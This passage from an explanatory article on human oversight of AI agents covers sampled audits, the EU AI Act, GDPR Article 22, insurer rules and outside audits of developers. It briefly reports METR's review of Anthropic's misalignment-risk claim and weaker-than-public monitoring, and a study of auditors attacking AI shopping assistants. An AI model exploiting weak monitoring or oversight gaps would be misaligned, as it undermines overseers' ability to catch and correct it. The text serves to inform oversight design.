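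| Response plan | Hold every exchange for approval, re-read the recorded errors, then replay old cases |
| Expiry | After six months, or on any change to the items in the scope |
| Names | Who proposed, who approved and who can reverse the decision |

The catch rate is easy to leave out, but it can reverse the result. If supervisors catch only 70% of errors in exchanges, as they did with the seeded returns, seven recorded errors probably mean about ten actual ones, and the agent would have failed a trial that allowed eight.

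If approval for reduced review has an expiry date, review goes back up unless someone renews the approval. Without an expiry date, reduced review continues by default, even after the people who approved it have left. At 23 working days a month, six months of this sampling plan produces about 3,200 reviews, enough to estimate a 2% error rate to within about 0.5 percentage points. If nothing in the scope has changed, renewal can rely on those reviews instead of a new trial.

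Arthurs would add complaints, the number of times people overrode the agent, and a history of changes to models and data. These are worth keeping because they can reveal problems the sample misses. The list also includes what the organisation changed after each audit, a good test of whether anyone reads the results. Some formal arrangements contain much less. For example, Utah's first prescribing contract set the number of patients for each stage but didn't say who had to approve moving to the next stage.

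### What the EU AI Act requires

An organisation can't always decide by itself who may reduce human review and who answers for it. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. Its main oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, which don't include an agent that settles refunds for kettles. According to the law firm Cooley, high-risk systems include those used in employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance.

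Suppose, though, that the retailer also has an agent decide whether customers may pay in instalments. The agent receives 200 applications a day and refuses 60. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, and the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also covers such decisions. If the retailer built the agent, it is both provider and deployer.

| Provision | Whom it binds | Applies from | Is a sampled audit enough? |
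|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | No: a person must also be able to override or stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | The same dates | For routine monitoring, unless the provider's instructions require more |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers | 2 August 2026, with little practical effect yet | Yes, as part of a wider monitoring system |
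| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make decisions about people | Already in force | No: the right belongs to each person affected |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the dates for Articles 14 and 26 in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The original deadline for uses such as credit was 2 August 2026.

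*Article 14*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, monitor it and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. For the instalment agent, a supervisor needs a way to reopen any one of the 60 refusals. Making sure an agent stops in a safe state takes some design work, because an agent that stops between cancelling an order and issuing the refund leaves the customer without the order or the money.

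Article 14 does not require a person to read every decision. The best evidence is that it requires a check on every case only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, random audits could therefore comply, but only if someone also has a working power to intervene. The position is less clear for actions that nobody can undo, because intervening afterwards would help little. For those, it is safer to read the article as requiring approval beforehand, since oversight measures must match the risk and the system's autonomy.

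*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

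The article also limits who may reduce review. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, though they may decide how to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the retailer buys a credit agent whose instructions require a person to confirm each refusal, it can't have people check only a 5% sample instead, however good the results of its own trial were.

Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough to investigate rare failures. If the agent discloses private data in one of every 1,000 cases, a retailer that reviews 300 random cases a month needs ten months for a 95% chance of seeing a disclosure. If it deletes logs after six months, it can't trace the earliest customers affected. Privacy law may limit how long the retailer can keep logs, so the record should state the retention period and the reason for it.

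Article 72 is the closest to the statistical monitoring that an audit sample provides. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, in proportion to the system's risks. Under the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. The article does not require anyone to intervene in individual cases.

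The postponement doesn't mention Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. That follows from the wording, but oddly, it means providers must check that their systems continue to meet requirements that don't apply yet, including Article 14.

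A system already on the market when the main duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendments don't settle whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change. If it does, a company could delay its oversight duties by keeping an old model, and the duties would apply once it first upgraded the model after December 2027.

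### When a person can demand a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

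Refusing an online credit application is a standard example of such a decision. Refusing a €40 refund probably isn't significant enough, though a customer who was legally owed the money could argue otherwise.

A sampled audit doesn't satisfy this rule. If supervisors read six of the day's 60 refusals, software alone has still decided the other 54. The retailer doesn't have to read all 60 if one of the exceptions applies, but it does need enough staff to respond to everyone who asks for reconsideration. If one refused applicant in ten asks and a proper reconsideration takes 20 minutes, that is two hours' work a day.

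The retailer can avoid the rule by having a supervisor approve each refusal only if the supervisor really decides. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A supervisor who accepts nearly everything the agent recommends therefore gives the retailer little legal protection.

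The rule may change. The Commission proposed to stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected. An early draft from the Council, which represents member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In October member states agreed on a position for negotiations with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The existing article applies until those negotiations produce a law.

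### Guidance for agents and rules for insurers

IMDA designed its 2026 framework in Singapore specifically for agents, whereas the AI Act's oversight articles cover AI systems in general. Under IMDA's voluntary framework, organisations should allocate responsibility among the people and companies involved in running an agent, and define when a person must approve its actions. A retailer whose staff approve large or irreversible payments and review a sample of the rest would fit that approach. The instalment agent would need more than this, because refusing credit can matter a great deal to the applicant even though it moves no money.

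US insurance regulators also avoid a fixed rate of review. Their national association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023 that states can issue to insurers. As Arthurs describes it, an insurer's controls should match the potential harm to consumers, the nature of the decision and the extent of human involvement. A random audit could therefore be enough for sorting incoming mail but too little for denying claims. Existing insurance law applies whether a person or a model makes the decision.

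The bulletin is more specific about evidence. Regulators may ask for an inventory of AI systems, the thresholds an insurer uses in oversight, and its documents on validation, auditing and model drift. By March 2026, 12 states were piloting a tool to help examiners gather such information. An examiner can't judge the result if an insurer reports only that it reviews 10% of cases, but can test a report that gives the error rate with its uncertainty interval, the share of errors reviewers catch, and the last three alarms. The same report would meet much of Article 26, so a company subject to both can keep one record.

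### Outside checks on developers

An organisation that rents a model depends on the developer's oversight, which it usually can't inspect. Lawmakers and governments have started to require or encourage outside audits. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028.

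A federal arrangement is moving faster but has less legal force. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

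In October, METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

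METR could therefore support the conclusion while doubting much of the argument for it. This matters for planning because limited capability will no longer be a reason to accept the conclusion as models improve. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a customer who had read only the public report would have been too confident in it.

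A favourable audit of a developer can justify trusting the model with access to company systems, but it wouldn't show whether the retailer's agent applies the returns policy correctly. The retailer still needs its own trial and sample for that.

Auditors increasingly use agents, and somebody has to check those agents too. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without help from agents. One agent suggested tests, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. With this help, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks.

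The help also changed how the auditors judged what they found. They often accepted the flagged failures and draft reports with little change, although the researchers had left the final decision to them. Suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. A higher success rate means that the auditors found weaknesses more efficiently, but it doesn't measure how many they missed.

A small group of four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what an audit had covered, whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix, and how well the auditing agents themselves worked. If a second agent checks the auditing agent, a third may have to check the second. Seeded errors, which also work for testing human reviewers, avoid relying on one agent's opinion of another. A company could plant 20 faults in a test copy of its system and count how many the audit finds. If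 it finds 15, its catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from 53% to 89%.

### Whether a required reviewer is a safeguard or a scapegoat

A human reviewer may catch an agent's errors, can listen to the people its decisions affect, and gives them somebody to hold responsible. Critics argue that requiring human review often protects the organisation more than the public. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because the reviewer takes the blame when a system fails despite having had little control over it.

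Suppose a manager at the retailer gives one supervisor eight hours to review 500 refunds, or just under a minute each. The agent gets 20 wrong, and at that speed the supervisor catches only eight. The other 12 wrong refunds go out, and the log lists the supervisor who approved them but not the manager who set the quota.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that most of the burden of overseeing agents now falls on users, but that developers and deployers should share it. Suppliers tell people to check outputs and prevent harm but rarely give them adequate means to do so. Official frameworks list what an overseer must be able to do but include little about whether anyone can realistically do it at every decision. Mitchell and colleagues still consider human oversight essential and want developers and employers to support it properly.

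Defenders of required review can accept all this and still point out that all 20 wrong refunds would have gone out without the supervisor. They can also cite Article 26, which places the duty on the deployer. An employer that gives its reviewers a minute per case has arguably failed to provide the "necessary support", and a supervisor could use that wording to demand more time. This is their best reply, because failing to equip a reviewer then counts against the employer. But the article sets no minimum time per case and no catch rate, so an employer can claim to comply without measuring either.

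The critics' best reply is that the eight errors count as a gain only if the retailer would have used the agent anyway. If managers released an agent with a 4% error rate because a person would approve each refund, the promise of review led to the 12 wrong payments. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, similarly argued in 2022 that requirements for human oversight can make flawed systems seem acceptable. He proposed that agencies should first have to show that their planned oversight works.

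That proposal is persuasive for routine approvals because the evidence is cheap to collect; the retailer spent €48 on reviewing forty seeded errors. If supervisors miss most of the errors, their approval shouldn't count as a safeguard in the decision to release the agent, and the manager who relied on it should answer for the result. Reviewers should answer for what they had the time, information and power to prevent. A supervisor who ignored a clear warning remains responsible even if the system around them was poor.

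The proposal is less persuasive for appeals, because the reviewer hears something new from the applicant and is more likely to find an error. Suppose three of the 60 refusals of instalment applications are wrong, and two of those three applicants are among the six who ask for a person. A third of the appealed refusals are then wrong, compared with 5% of all refusals, so the reviewer does not have to stay alert through a long run of correct decisions. The third applicant does not appeal, and the retailer can find mistakes like that one only by sampling unchallenged refusals.
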